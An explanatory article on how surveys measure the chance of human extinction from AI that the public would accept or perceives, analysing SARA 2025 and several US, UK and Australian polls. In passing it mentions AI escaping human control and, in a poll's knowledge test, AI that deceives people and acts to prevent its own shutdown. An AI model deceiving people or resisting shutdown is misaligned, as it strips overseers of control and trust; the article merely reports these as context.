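# What chance of human extinction from AI the public says it would accept

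## What a question about tolerable risk asks

Some opinion surveys ask people what chance of human extinction they would accept in return for the possible benefits of artificial intelligence (AI). A tolerated probability is the highest chance of a harm that a person says they would accept, given stated or assumed benefits. The question reflects a worry that AI systems more capable than people might escape human control or help somebody build a weapon that kills everyone. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within weeks, pollsters had asked the public about the statement. Most asked whether people agreed with it or how likely they thought extinction was. Far fewer have asked what chance of extinction people would accept.

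### Tolerated and perceived probability

A person's perceived probability of a harm is how likely they think it is to happen. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The estimated median for the adult population was 15%. That figure does not show what chance of extinction those adults would accept.

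A woman might put the chance of human extinction from AI at 15%, the median answer, and be unwilling to accept any chance of it. Her neighbour might think extinction from AI is impossible, yet tell a pollster he would accept a 1% chance of it for a cure for cancer. She has a reason to want AI development stopped, because the risk she perceives is greater than the risk she would tolerate, but he does not. A third person might also put the chance at 15%, tolerate 20%, and want the work to continue.

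An answer of zero means something different when people are asked how likely extinction is than when they are asked what chance of it they would accept. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 13% of US adults would put the chance of extinction at exactly zero, which means they think it cannot happen. Someone who says zero is the highest chance they would accept may well think extinction is possible.

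Economists make the same distinction in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. They don't predict the true figure, because the uncertainty is so large, and instead ask what maximum a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth. News coverage tends to conflate the two. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared a 10% estimate from inside an AI laboratory with ordinary life, where "almost nobody would tolerate that risk" from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The 10% is a perceived probability, but the claim about ordinary life is about what people would tolerate, and testing it requires a different question.

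"Tolerate" also has a narrower sense. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), a public guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. Tolerating a risk means living with it for certain benefits, trusting that somebody is controlling it properly and will reduce it further where possible, while accepting it means taking it pretty well as it is. A respondent who ticks "acceptable" in a poll about AI could mean either.

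### What the wording has to settle

An answer of "1%" means little unless the question specifies several things, beginning with the harm. In this literature, catastrophe means a very large loss of life short of extinction, but researchers set different thresholds. PPC Land reported that a 2026 study by two MIT groups included more than 1 million deaths among its criteria. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people. Some questions also cover harms other than death. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard book talk about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", a phrase they took from a survey of AI researchers. People could survive disempowerment, so a reply to that question is not an estimate of extinction alone.

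One way to compare harms of different sizes is to count expected deaths, the number of people an event would kill multiplied by the chance that it happens. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction comes to 80 million expected deaths, while a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills 1 million comes to 100,000. The chance of extinction would have to fall to 1 in 80,000 to match that lower figure. This measure treats a 1% chance of losing everybody as equal to the certain loss of 80 million people. Many would deny that these are equally bad, since humanity would recover from losing 80 million people but not from extinction. The measure also leaves out everyone not yet born.

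The question must also specify a time period. Rethink Priorities asked about extinction by 2100, while the MIT groups asked about the five years to late 2030. YouGov, the polling company, asked Americans how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or one million years. A person could tolerate a 1% chance of extinction over one million years but be appalled by a 1% chance over the next decade.

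Nor is a date enough if the respondent cannot tell whether the percentage applies to each year or to the whole period. Suppose that the chance of extinction is 1% a year. The chance of getting through one year is then 0.99, and the chance of getting through 50 years in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.605. The total chance of extinction over those 50 years is what remains:

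1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395, or about 39.5%.

The total is less than 50% because humanity can go extinct in a given year only if it has survived the years before. Someone who meant to accept a total risk of 1% over 50 years was accepting only about 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. These calculations assume that the risk is the same every year. If most of the risk falls in the few years when AI first overtakes people, a yearly rate describes it poorly, and it is better to ask about the total.

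How much risk is tolerable also depends on the benefit, and with no benefit the sensible answer is zero. A cure for cancer might justify a risk that cheaper software would not, and a guaranteed cure is worth more than a possible one. Who receives the benefit matters too. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people living near it while people further away share the benefits, and notes that society can also shift risk onto later generations. Extinction from AI would fall on everyone, including people who never used AI or profited from it. An 80-year-old with cancer and a healthy child would gain very different amounts from the same medical advance. A respondent may therefore need to know whether they are choosing for themselves or for the whole world. HSE observes that people demand much lower risk from activities that others impose on them than from those they choose.

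The last part of the question is the alternative, meaning what happens if the public refuses the AI in question. Life might go on as now, or a rival country might build the same system with less care. Refusing AI could also carry its own risk, if humanity then faced a pandemic that AI could have stopped. Suppose that other dangers carry a 2% chance of extinction this century, and that AI would halve that while adding 1.5 percentage points itself. The total would rise from 2% to about 2.5%, so the respondent would be accepting half a percentage point of extra risk, though the question may mention only the 1.5. AI companies have a similar difficulty with baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly measure the risk that a system adds to some starting point, which may be human performance, the firm's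 own previous model or a competitor's model. If each new system is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last, total risk can climb without anyone having agreed to the increase.

Survey writers can settle part of this by stating an assumption. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They acknowledge that the added words may have raised estimates.

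### Four ways to ask

Each wording in this part is an illustration, not a quotation from a survey.

The most direct way is to ask for a number, as in "AI could cure most cancers. What is the highest chance of human extinction by 2100 that you would accept in return?" Only this form gives a tolerated probability for each person without further work. However, the average reply can mislead. When Rethink Priorities let people name their own figure for perceived probability, the mean was 26%, the median 15% and the most common answer about 1%. Very small probabilities are also hard to record, because somebody who would accept one in a million has to type 0.0001 into a box marked "per cent" and may well enter 0 or 1 instead.

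Pollsters can state the chance of extinction themselves instead of asking people to name one. For example, they might ask, "AI would double everyone's income, with a 2% chance of human extinction by 2100. Should the world go ahead?" A trade-off question like this sets a risk against a benefit or a delay and asks whether the exchange is acceptable. Someone who says yes would tolerate a chance of at least 2%, while someone who says no might tolerate 1.9% or no chance at all. A single question of this kind, such as the one from a 2025 Australian survey described in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), can therefore show only how many people would accept the stated chance. To find the chance at which half of people refuse, researchers have to give different groups different chances. People may also refuse because they doubt the income would ever arrive,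 which has little to do with the risk.

A comparison question asks how safe AI should be relative to a familiar hazard, for example "Should AI be less safe than driving a car, about as safe, or safer?" Respondents don't need to understand percentages, and their answers show what standard they have in mind. But the analyst has to convert those answers into a number, and must choose between the risk of a single trip, a year of driving and a lifetime of it. The kind of harm also differs, since a car crash kills a handful of people at a time. HSE warns that an identical risk from two hazards "does not mean the same thing to everyone". And "safer" is an easy answer when the question doesn't mention what people would have to give up for the extra safety.

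A delay question does specify what a lower risk would require, as in "Waiting 15 years would cut the chance of human extinction from AI from 4% to 1%. Would you wait?" By lengthening the delay until support drops sharply, a researcher can learn how much time people would give up for a given reduction in risk. A yes still doesn't show that the person tolerates the remaining 1%, because both options carry some risk, and someone who would rather abandon AI altogether will choose to wait as the closest option available. Zero-risk bias, a preference for removing a small risk entirely over a larger reduction in a bigger one, might also lead more people to support a delay that cut the chance from 1% to zero than one that cut it from 4% to 1%.

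### Who answers

A representative sample is one that the pollster has chosen or weighted to match the population on traits such as age, sex and region. Weighting means counting some answers more than others. If women make up 60% of respondents but 51% of the population, each woman's answer counts as 0.85 of a response and each man's as about 1.2. Rethink Priorities used a more elaborate form of weighting on 2,407 people from an online panel. It modelled how answers varied with traits such as age, income, education and party, then predicted the answers of the US adult population from its known make-up. The margin of error is how far a result might be off because of chance in who was sampled. For a random sample of 1,000 people who split evenly on a question, it is about 3 percentage points either way at the usual 95% level, and for 2,407 it is about 2. Weighting usually widens it somewhat.

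The margin of error covers only chance differences between the sample and the population. An online panel also misses people who never go online, about 7% of US adults in 2021, and some people who are invited to a survey decline. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to a survey on AI's future. He refused after reading the questions because he thought they promoted the idea of an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Samples can also be skewed by who chooses to be there. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares questioned had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people they analysed was between 40% and 60%, while AI researchers asked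 nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The two surveys differed in other ways too, but questioning more people at the same talk would not have made the sample more representative of the public.

### Why regulators want a tolerated level

A regulator needs a tolerated level of risk to tell when a safety measure is good enough. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes three tests for an industrial risk. Some risks are so great that the regulator must refuse them, some are so small that no further precaution is necessary, and any risk in between must be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable, given the benefits and the cost of reducing it further. Somebody has to decide where the upper and lower limits fall. HSE wrote its guide after Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that public opinion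 should underlie the evaluation of risk. HSE held that experts alone should not make the final judgement, because other people have to bear the risk.

There are few set limits on tolerable risk for AI. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish a capability threshold, the level of capability at which a system counts as too dangerous, from a risk threshold, which states how much harm at what probability would be too much. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies mostly use capability thresholds, which serve as a proxy for risk but don't measure it. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a meeting of experts from government, industry and elsewhere. Participants described thresholds as answers to the question "how safe is safe enough?", said they depend heavily on value judgements, and wanted the public involved in setting them.

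Government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, according to CFG, a European think tank. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European Union's code of practice for AI requires companies to set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance but lets them choose the level. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read the published safety policies of 12 AI companies and found none that expressed its tolerance for risk as a probability combined with a severity. Almost none described seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. OpenAI came closer than most, because its policy quantified severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars), but it did not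 give the probability of such harm it would accept.

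## Surveys that ask people to accept or refuse a stated risk

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025 asked 933 Australians to weigh a stated chance of AI catastrophe against benefits or delay. It appears to be the only published survey of a country's public to ask whether people would accept a stated probability of disaster from AI. Noetel, the University of Queensland psychologist whose team built the survey, reports that half of the respondents would refuse even a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. He also reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the chance from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would still support a 50-year delay.

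### Who ran SARA 2025

If the 933 people were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 3.2 percentage points for a result near 50% and about 2.6 points for a result of 80%. The true share of Australians who would refuse the 1% risk could then be anywhere from about 47% to 53%, so it's unclear whether they are a majority. The margin of error leaves no such doubt about the ten-year delay. It's unclear how far the sample departs from a random one, because Noetel's article does not explain how his team recruited or weighted the respondents, when it questioned them or who paid for the work. The fieldwork must have finished by 26 November 2025, the date that the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) gives for the technical report.

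Noetel has a declared interest in the subject. His staff profile, the University of Queensland's *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*, describes research into the risks from advanced AI and policies to reduce them. He also chairs Effective Altruism Australia, which directs more than A$7.5 million a year to programmes it considers cost-effective. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. In his article, Noetel uses the survey to argue against the Productivity Commission, an Australian government advisory body that wants AI-specific regulation to be a "last resort". His interest doesn't make the count of answers wrong, but whoever writes a trade-off question also picks the percentage and the benefit, and a different choice of either could have produced a different headline.

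### What refusing 1% shows

Noetel reports that about half of respondents refused the 1% risk, but not how many of the rest accepted it and how many, if the question allowed it, were unsure. On another question, his team made people choose, and 74% feared that the government would regulate AI too little while 26% feared it would regulate too much. If the 1% question also made people choose, about half accepted the risk and the median tolerated probability was close to 1%. If, say, 15% were unsure, then only 35% accepted it, 59% of those who took a side refused, and the median among those who took a side was below 1%.

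Noetel writes that even the lowest expert estimate he cites, 2%, far exceeds what the public will tolerate. That is fair for the half who refused a 1% chance, since they should also refuse 2% on the same terms. For the rest, it depends on the highest risk they would accept, which could be just above 1% or as high as 10%.

The harm is also loosely defined. Noetel's article mentions biological weapons and nuclear strikes but does not say how many people would have to die for an event to count as a catastrophe. If respondents pictured an event that kills one million people, a 1% chance of it would mean 10,000 expected deaths, compared with 80 million for a 1% chance of extinction. About 10,000 people die on the world's roads every three days. Refusing an end to climate change and 20 more years of life to avoid that many expected deaths would be extraordinarily strict.

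Self-interest alone would not lead many people to refuse. Take a 45-year-old who expects to live another 40 years, and suppose that the catastrophe would kill her at once. A 1% chance of it costs her 0.4 years of life on average, and a 99% chance of 20 extra years brings her 19.8. The chance *p* at which she would break even is the one that makes the expected loss equal the expected gain:

40*p* = 20(1 − *p*), so *p* = 1/3.

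For a 25-year-old with 60 years left, the break-even chance is still 25%. People who refused at 1% must have cared about something besides their own expected years, or rejected the terms of the question. They may have had good reasons, such as concern for their children or for the billions of people who would be exposed to the risk without having agreed to it, or a belief that human extinction is far worse than the sum of the individual deaths. But someone who reacted to the word "catastrophic" without doing the arithmetic would also have refused.

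Some of the Australians who refused may not have wanted both benefits on offer, a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the US firm Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 American adults to rate possible reasons for developing AI. Curing diseases was rated a good reason to develop systems as capable as human experts by 83% and a bad one by 8%. For superhuman AI, the benefit was ending "disease, aging, and death", which 58% considered a good reason and 22% a bad one. Unease about superhuman AI probably accounts for some of that drop, but some people find the prospect of much longer lives unappealing or unfair, so the extra 20 years might have put some Australians off. Respondents who think that wind farms and batteries will solve climate change anyway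 would gain nothing from having AI do it. To learn how much each benefit matters to people, a researcher would have to offer one group a solution to climate change, another the extra years and a third both.

Respondents could also have doubted the 1% figure. Only 23% of SARA's respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Someone who distrusts the industry may hear "a 1% chance" and assume that the real chance is 10%. If they then refuse, they are responding to a 10% risk, even though the question stated a figure so that everyone would judge the same risk. An interviewer could check for this by asking people afterwards what chance they had in mind.

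### Ten years, or fifty

The delay questions are closer to the choice that governments face, because they compare two ways of developing AI. If the catastrophe is extinction, a ten-year delay that cuts its chance from 5% to 0.5% reduces expected deaths from 400 million to 40 million.

Although half refused a 1% risk, 80% supported an option that leaves a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. If all 933 people answered both questions, at least 30% of them must have done both, because 80% and 50% add up to 130%. A few of these people may have a limit between 0.5% and 1%, but most of them probably chose the lower of the two risks on offer without considering 0.5% acceptable.

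The 20% who did not support the ten-year delay are hard to interpret because they may have had different reasons. Some presumably want AI's benefits sooner. Others may have been unsure, or may have thought that a delay in Australia would achieve nothing while companies in the United States and China carried on. A person who thinks nobody should ever build advanced AI could also reject the delay because it is temporary, and Bryson Gillette found that 30% of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed.

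Support for the 50-year delay is the more surprising result. A 45-year-old who backs it will probably die before the AI arrives, so she is giving up all its benefits to herself to make other people safer. If the longer delay brought the same reduction in risk, from 5% to 0.5%, each year of waiting removed 0.09 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.45 for the ten-year delay. Yet making the wait five times as long reduced support by less than 30 percentage points. Either most Australians would give up a great deal to avoid a catastrophe, or "50 years" didn't feel like much of a sacrifice.

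Noetel's account of the question mentions the reduction in risk and the length of the wait, but not what people would go without in the meantime, which could include many lives saved by AI. About 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in a decade. If the catastrophe is extinction, a ten-year delay saves roughly 360 million expected lives, so it would lead to more deaths than it prevented only if AI could have prevented over 60% of all deaths during that decade. Over a 50-year delay, about 3 billion people would die, and the threshold falls to 12%. That is still a lot to expect of any technology, but someone hopeful about AI and medicine might expect it.

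The answer changes completely if the catastrophe kills one million people. Cutting the chance of that from 5% to 0.5% saves 45,000 expected lives, and AI would have to prevent fewer than one in 10,000 of the decade's deaths for the delay to do more harm than good. So 80% support for waiting is either easy to justify or very hard to justify, depending on what people took the word "catastrophic" to mean. (Counting people not yet born would add enormously to the case for delay if the harm is extinction.)

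### How few polls state a probability

PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* suggests that questions like SARA's are rare. It lists more than a dozen polls of the public in the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Australia. They measure worry about AI, belief that it will cause extinction, or support for policies such as a pause or a treaty. None of the entries describes a question that states a chance of disaster and asks people to accept or refuse it. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, so it would have good reason to publicize such a result if it knew of one.

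One website from outside the polling industry asks anyone who visits it to accept or refuse a gamble. In its scenario, experts are confident that they can build superintelligence, and a global majority vote will decide whether they do. If they build it, there is a 90% chance of a utopia in which medicine can cure every disease, people live as long as they want and everyone is wealthier than the richest person is now, and a 10% chance that every human being dies.

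This wording is better than SARA's in some ways. The harm is clearly extinction, the two outcomes add up to 100%, and voters know they are deciding for the whole world. Anyone who votes yes would accept a 10% chance of extinction, and perhaps a higher one, in return for that utopia. Voters still don't learn what would happen if most people voted no, such as whether the experts would try again ten years later with a safer design. They also read that some researchers and executives put the real risk at between 10% and 20%, which might make a 10% chance seem more frightening to some people and more normal to others.

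The tally cannot represent the public, because the voters choose themselves. If 30% of people would vote yes, and they were three times as likely as everyone else to follow a link about superintelligence, the page would record 90 yes votes for every 70 no votes, a 56% majority in favour. A link that circulated mainly among people who fear AI would instead understate support.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies of how 2,147 people in the United States and China think about extinction from any cause. The median American estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5%, but people thought the chance would need to be around 30% for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The 30% reflects how people rank priorities, not the risk they would accept. Someone who ranks hospitals above preventing extinction when the chance is 20% has not agreed to let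 a company create a 20% chance of extinction in return for a benefit. Treating the 30% as an accepted risk would make the public seem about 30 times more tolerant than the Australian result suggests. The same participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction than it does.

Most people treat avoiding extinction as one important problem among several. That finding rules out one reading of SARA, in which people refuse a 1% risk because they put avoiding extinction before everything else. They can still object strongly to somebody adding to the danger, just as a person might rank road safety below education and still refuse a ride from a drunk driver.

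Other polls cite extinction as a reason to hold back on AI without giving a probability. When Bryson Gillette presented "potential extinction of humanity" as a reason against developing superhuman AI, 66% of respondents called it a good reason and 23% a bad one. For each of five other risks, between 61% and 66% called it a good reason. The lowest figure was for the transformation of human society and values, five points below extinction.

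The question gave no probability, which may explain some of this. A respondent who thinks AI has a one in a billion chance of killing everyone could sensibly call extinction a bad reason to stop and social upheaval a good one, because upheaval is much more likely. Had the question stated a 1% chance of extinction, answers about the two risks might have differed much more. The wording may also have confused some of the 23%, who had to call something a bad reason *not* to develop a technology.

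### A settled refusal, or a product of the wording

One poll with 933 respondents can't establish that the public refuses a 1% risk, but the finding is more convincing because people also gave cautious answers to many other questions. In SARA itself, 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, and 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a US research and polling organisation, reports that 82% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The institute also described federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and at least 59% supported it each time. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after it was confirmed to be safe and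 controllable.

If 30% would never allow superhuman AI, about 34% would allow it once somebody had confirmed it was safe. The 30% resemble people who would refuse any stated risk. Nobody asked the 34% whether "safe" meant a chance of disaster of zero, one in a million or one in a hundred, so we don't know how much risk they would accept.

Bryson Gillette tested American respondents on what AI systems can already do, and 79% of those with high scores called potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, against 48% of those with low scores. This partly contradicts the common suspicion that people refuse small risks because they know little about AI and would worry less if they learned more. But the test may have tilted the result, because it gave marks for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so people who had followed the alarming news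 about AI were bound to score higher. Among people who worked in AI or machine learning, who know the field in a different way, 52% supported unrestricted development, perhaps because their experience reassures them or because their income depends on the industry.

Views about extinction may also be hard to change by argument. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, reasoned arguments did little to change how important participants considered preventing extinction relative to other issues. This supports the idea that these views are settled, but the finding is about priorities, and nobody has run the equivalent test on whether people would accept a 1% risk.

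The main evidence on the other side is that answers change substantially with the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. When the only other choice was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, compared with 21% when the other choice was mandatory safety standards. The institute interprets this as voters mostly rejecting the absence of rules. It also found that support for a ban on local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules, even though the ban was worded the same way both times.

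SARA's delay question resembles the version with 63% support, because it offered people a delay or a 5% chance of catastrophe. If it had offered a third option, such as strict testing that cut the chance to 1% without any delay, some of the 80% would surely have taken it, and others would have kept to the lower risk. The same doubt applies to the 1% question. A respondent who imagines that refusal leads to a safer version of the same AI a few years later gives up much less by refusing than one who imagines that it means no cure for her illness.

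Two Australian polls suggest that answers to even the simplest question about AI's risks and benefits depend partly on how pollsters ask it. The Lowy Institute, a think tank, found that 64% of Australians said the risks outweigh the benefits and 34% said the reverse, so almost everyone chose a side. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that 46% said the risks outweigh the benefits. Differences in samples and dates may account for part of the 18-point gap, but a poll that lets people say "about equal" will usually find fewer on either side than one that makes them choose. Lowy's figure had also risen by 12 points since 2024, so opinion isn't fully settled, even if it is moving towards caution.

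*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters by the magazine The Argument. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. This low priority suggests that many people had thought little about the risk before a pollster raised it. It doesn't prove that people who refuse the risk in surveys are insincere, since they may see no candidate who would act on it or may be more worried about next month's rent.

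These surveys are much stronger evidence that the public wants caution than they are for any particular limit on acceptable risk. Majorities prefer lower risk and more oversight under many different wordings, in more than one country, and there is no reason to think a new poll would find the public eager to take the risk. The 1% figure comes from one question with one package of benefits. If Noetel's team had asked about 0.1% instead and half had refused that too, the public's limit would have looked ten times lower.

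Researchers could test whether the size of the risk affects people's answers by randomly assigning respondents to five groups, offering every group the same benefit and the same alternative, and varying only the chance of extinction, say 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% or 10%. If people have real limits, refusals should climb steadily as the risk rises. If about half refuse at every level, they are reacting to the idea of extinction and paying little attention to the percentage. A sample the size of SARA's would be too small to do this well, because each group would have about 187 people and a margin of error of roughly 7 points. Groups of 1,000 would reduce the margin to about 3 points.

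## What chance of extinction the public thinks it already faces

Pollsters ask people how likely extinction from AI is, or how much it worries them, far more often than they ask what chance of it people would accept. The share of people who seem alarmed ranges from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters, depending on the question.

### Why the average misleads

The oldest of these polls to ask for a number, run by Rethink Priorities in June 2023, found a mean of 26%, a median of 15% and a most common answer of 1%. Ten people who answered 0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 85% would produce the same three figures. Six of those ten answers are below the mean, and none falls between 20% and 30%. If the person who answered 85% had said 35% instead, the mean would drop to 21% and the median would stay at 15%.

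A newspaper that reported "Americans put the chance of extinction at 26%" would therefore be describing hardly anyone's answer. The most common answer can mislead in the other direction, because only two of these ten people gave it. Rethink Priorities advised anyone reporting such percentages to show the full distribution of answers instead of a single figure.

Rethink Priorities estimated in June that only 13% of adults would put the chance of extinction at exactly zero. But in April, when it asked about extinction using words instead of numbers, an estimated 66% thought it "not at all likely". Opinion probably didn't change much in between. On a separate question about worry over AI in daily life, a randomly chosen adult in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one chosen in April, where 50% would mean no difference.

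If beliefs about extinction were just as stable, at least 16% of adults would have called it "not at all likely" on one survey and put the chance at 15% or more on the other, because the two groups, at 66% and 50%, add up to 116%. A 15% chance is close to the odds of dying in one round of Russian roulette. Either people use "not at all likely" very loosely, or they give higher answers when they can enter any number from 0 to 100. The June respondents also didn't act like people facing that much danger. An estimated 68% of adults worried "only a little bit" or less about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

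### Polls from 2024 to the summer of 2026

The first edition of SARA surveyed 1,141 Australian adults in January and February 2024, and about one in three thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Respondents ranked AI as the third most likely cause of extinction, behind nuclear war and climate change but ahead of a pandemic or an asteroid. About eight in ten agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, so close to half of the sample must have wanted it to be a priority without thinking extinction from AI even moderately likely. It is sensible to hold both views, which is a reason not to treat agreement with the 2023 statement on extinction as a sign that people expect it.

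The polling company Roy Morgan surveyed 3,543 Australians by text message between 2 and 4 October 2025 and weighted the replies. In a yes-or-no question, it asked whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (Roy Morgan, 2025) reports that 25% said yes, up from 20% in 2023. The share was highest among people aged 25 to 34 (32%) and lowest among those over 65 (21%). Men and women barely differed.

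Taken literally, the question called for a yes from anyone who thought the chance was above zero, even if only one in a million. It's hard to believe that 75% of Australians think extinction impossible when only about 13% of Americans do. Most of those who said no presumably took "a risk" to mean "a serious risk", and each decided for themselves how big a serious risk is. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, since Roy Morgan put this one last, after asking people to explain in their own words why AI did or didn't create more problems than it solved.

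Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults between 23 and 27 October, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Android Central reported that most of them thought AI would destroy humanity one day, and that 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". If more than half gave the first answer, at least 11% gave both. The two answers are compatible, because a terrorist could use an AI less intelligent than humans to design a virus. But the more likely explanation for the overlap is that people will call almost any prediction about AI "somewhat likely" unless it sounds absurd.

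Seven months later, The Argument's poll of registered voters found that only 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, as Jain reported. The wording explains the difference better than a change in opinion would, since AI kept improving over that winter. "One day" has no deadline, and some people who expect AI to "destroy humanity" may mean that it will ruin society or human character without killing everyone.

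YouGov has the longest run of answers to a single question. In April 2023 it asked 20,810 US adults "how concerned, if at all," they were about the possibility of AI ending the human race. 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%. By the end of 2024 the total had fallen to 36% in a sample of 1,110, according to MarketingProfs. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, when 16% of the 1,112 people surveyed were very concerned. Each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the six-point rise from March to June is only just larger than chance could produce.

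In early 2026 YouGov asked a broader question, about the possibility that *a technology* would end the human race, and 41% were concerned, about the same as for AI alone. The total should have been higher, because technology includes nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI. People seem to respond to whatever the wording brings to mind, and "technology" perhaps makes them think of things like phones.

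### September 2026

Several warnings from inside the industry reached the public that September. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". He claimed the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay urging American AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it.

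The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, asking how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Landymore reports that 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

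The question was about what AI *could* do, so some of the 17% who were almost certain that it could destroy humanity may have meant that it will have the power to, as nuclear weapons already do, and still expect humanity to survive. If all 17% meant that the chance of extinction was 90% or more, they alone would put Americans' average estimate above 15%, even if everyone else had answered zero.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, so many of the 73% may have been thinking of people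 misusing AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though "harm" is much weaker than "extinction".

YouGov repeated its 2023 question that month. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity had risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged, at 45% in 2023 and 44% in the new poll. A separate poll by YouGov and The Economist, taken from 18 to 21 September, found a similar divide by party. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

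YouGov examined British opinion after a week of such warnings and reported its finding in the title of its article, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. On 10 September, YouGov had also asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". That wording asks whether the idea should be taken seriously, which is different from asking whether it's likely. For example, a house fire is a realistic prospect for anyone who owns a cooker, even though most cooker owners will never have a fire.

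### The same beliefs, several headlines

Much of the disagreement between these polls could arise even if every sample held the same beliefs. The ten imaginary people from earlier gave answers of 0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 85%. If a pollster asks them whether extinction is likely, and they take "likely" to mean at least an even chance, three of them (30%) will say yes, which is close to The Argument's 27%. If another pollster asks the same people whether the risk is at least moderate, and they count anything from 10% upwards as moderate, six (60%) will say yes, which is close to Politico's 63%.

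People disagree on where these words begin, and the cut-offs here are guesses. Kestin and Soares avoided some of this problem in their survey at Harvard by printing a label beside each range of percentages. Under 5% was "very unlikely or impossible", 5% to 20% was "unlikely" and 20% to 40% was "possible but unlikely". The median American in 2023 put the chance of extinction from AI at 15%, which is "unlikely" by those labels. A reporter could accurately describe that answer as "unlikely" or as about the chance of dying in Russian roulette.

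The lowest range groups people who think extinction is impossible with people who put the chance at 4%. This range matters most for a study of tolerance, because someone who would accept a 1% chance has good reason to object if she believes the chance is 4%, but no reason to if she believes it's zero.

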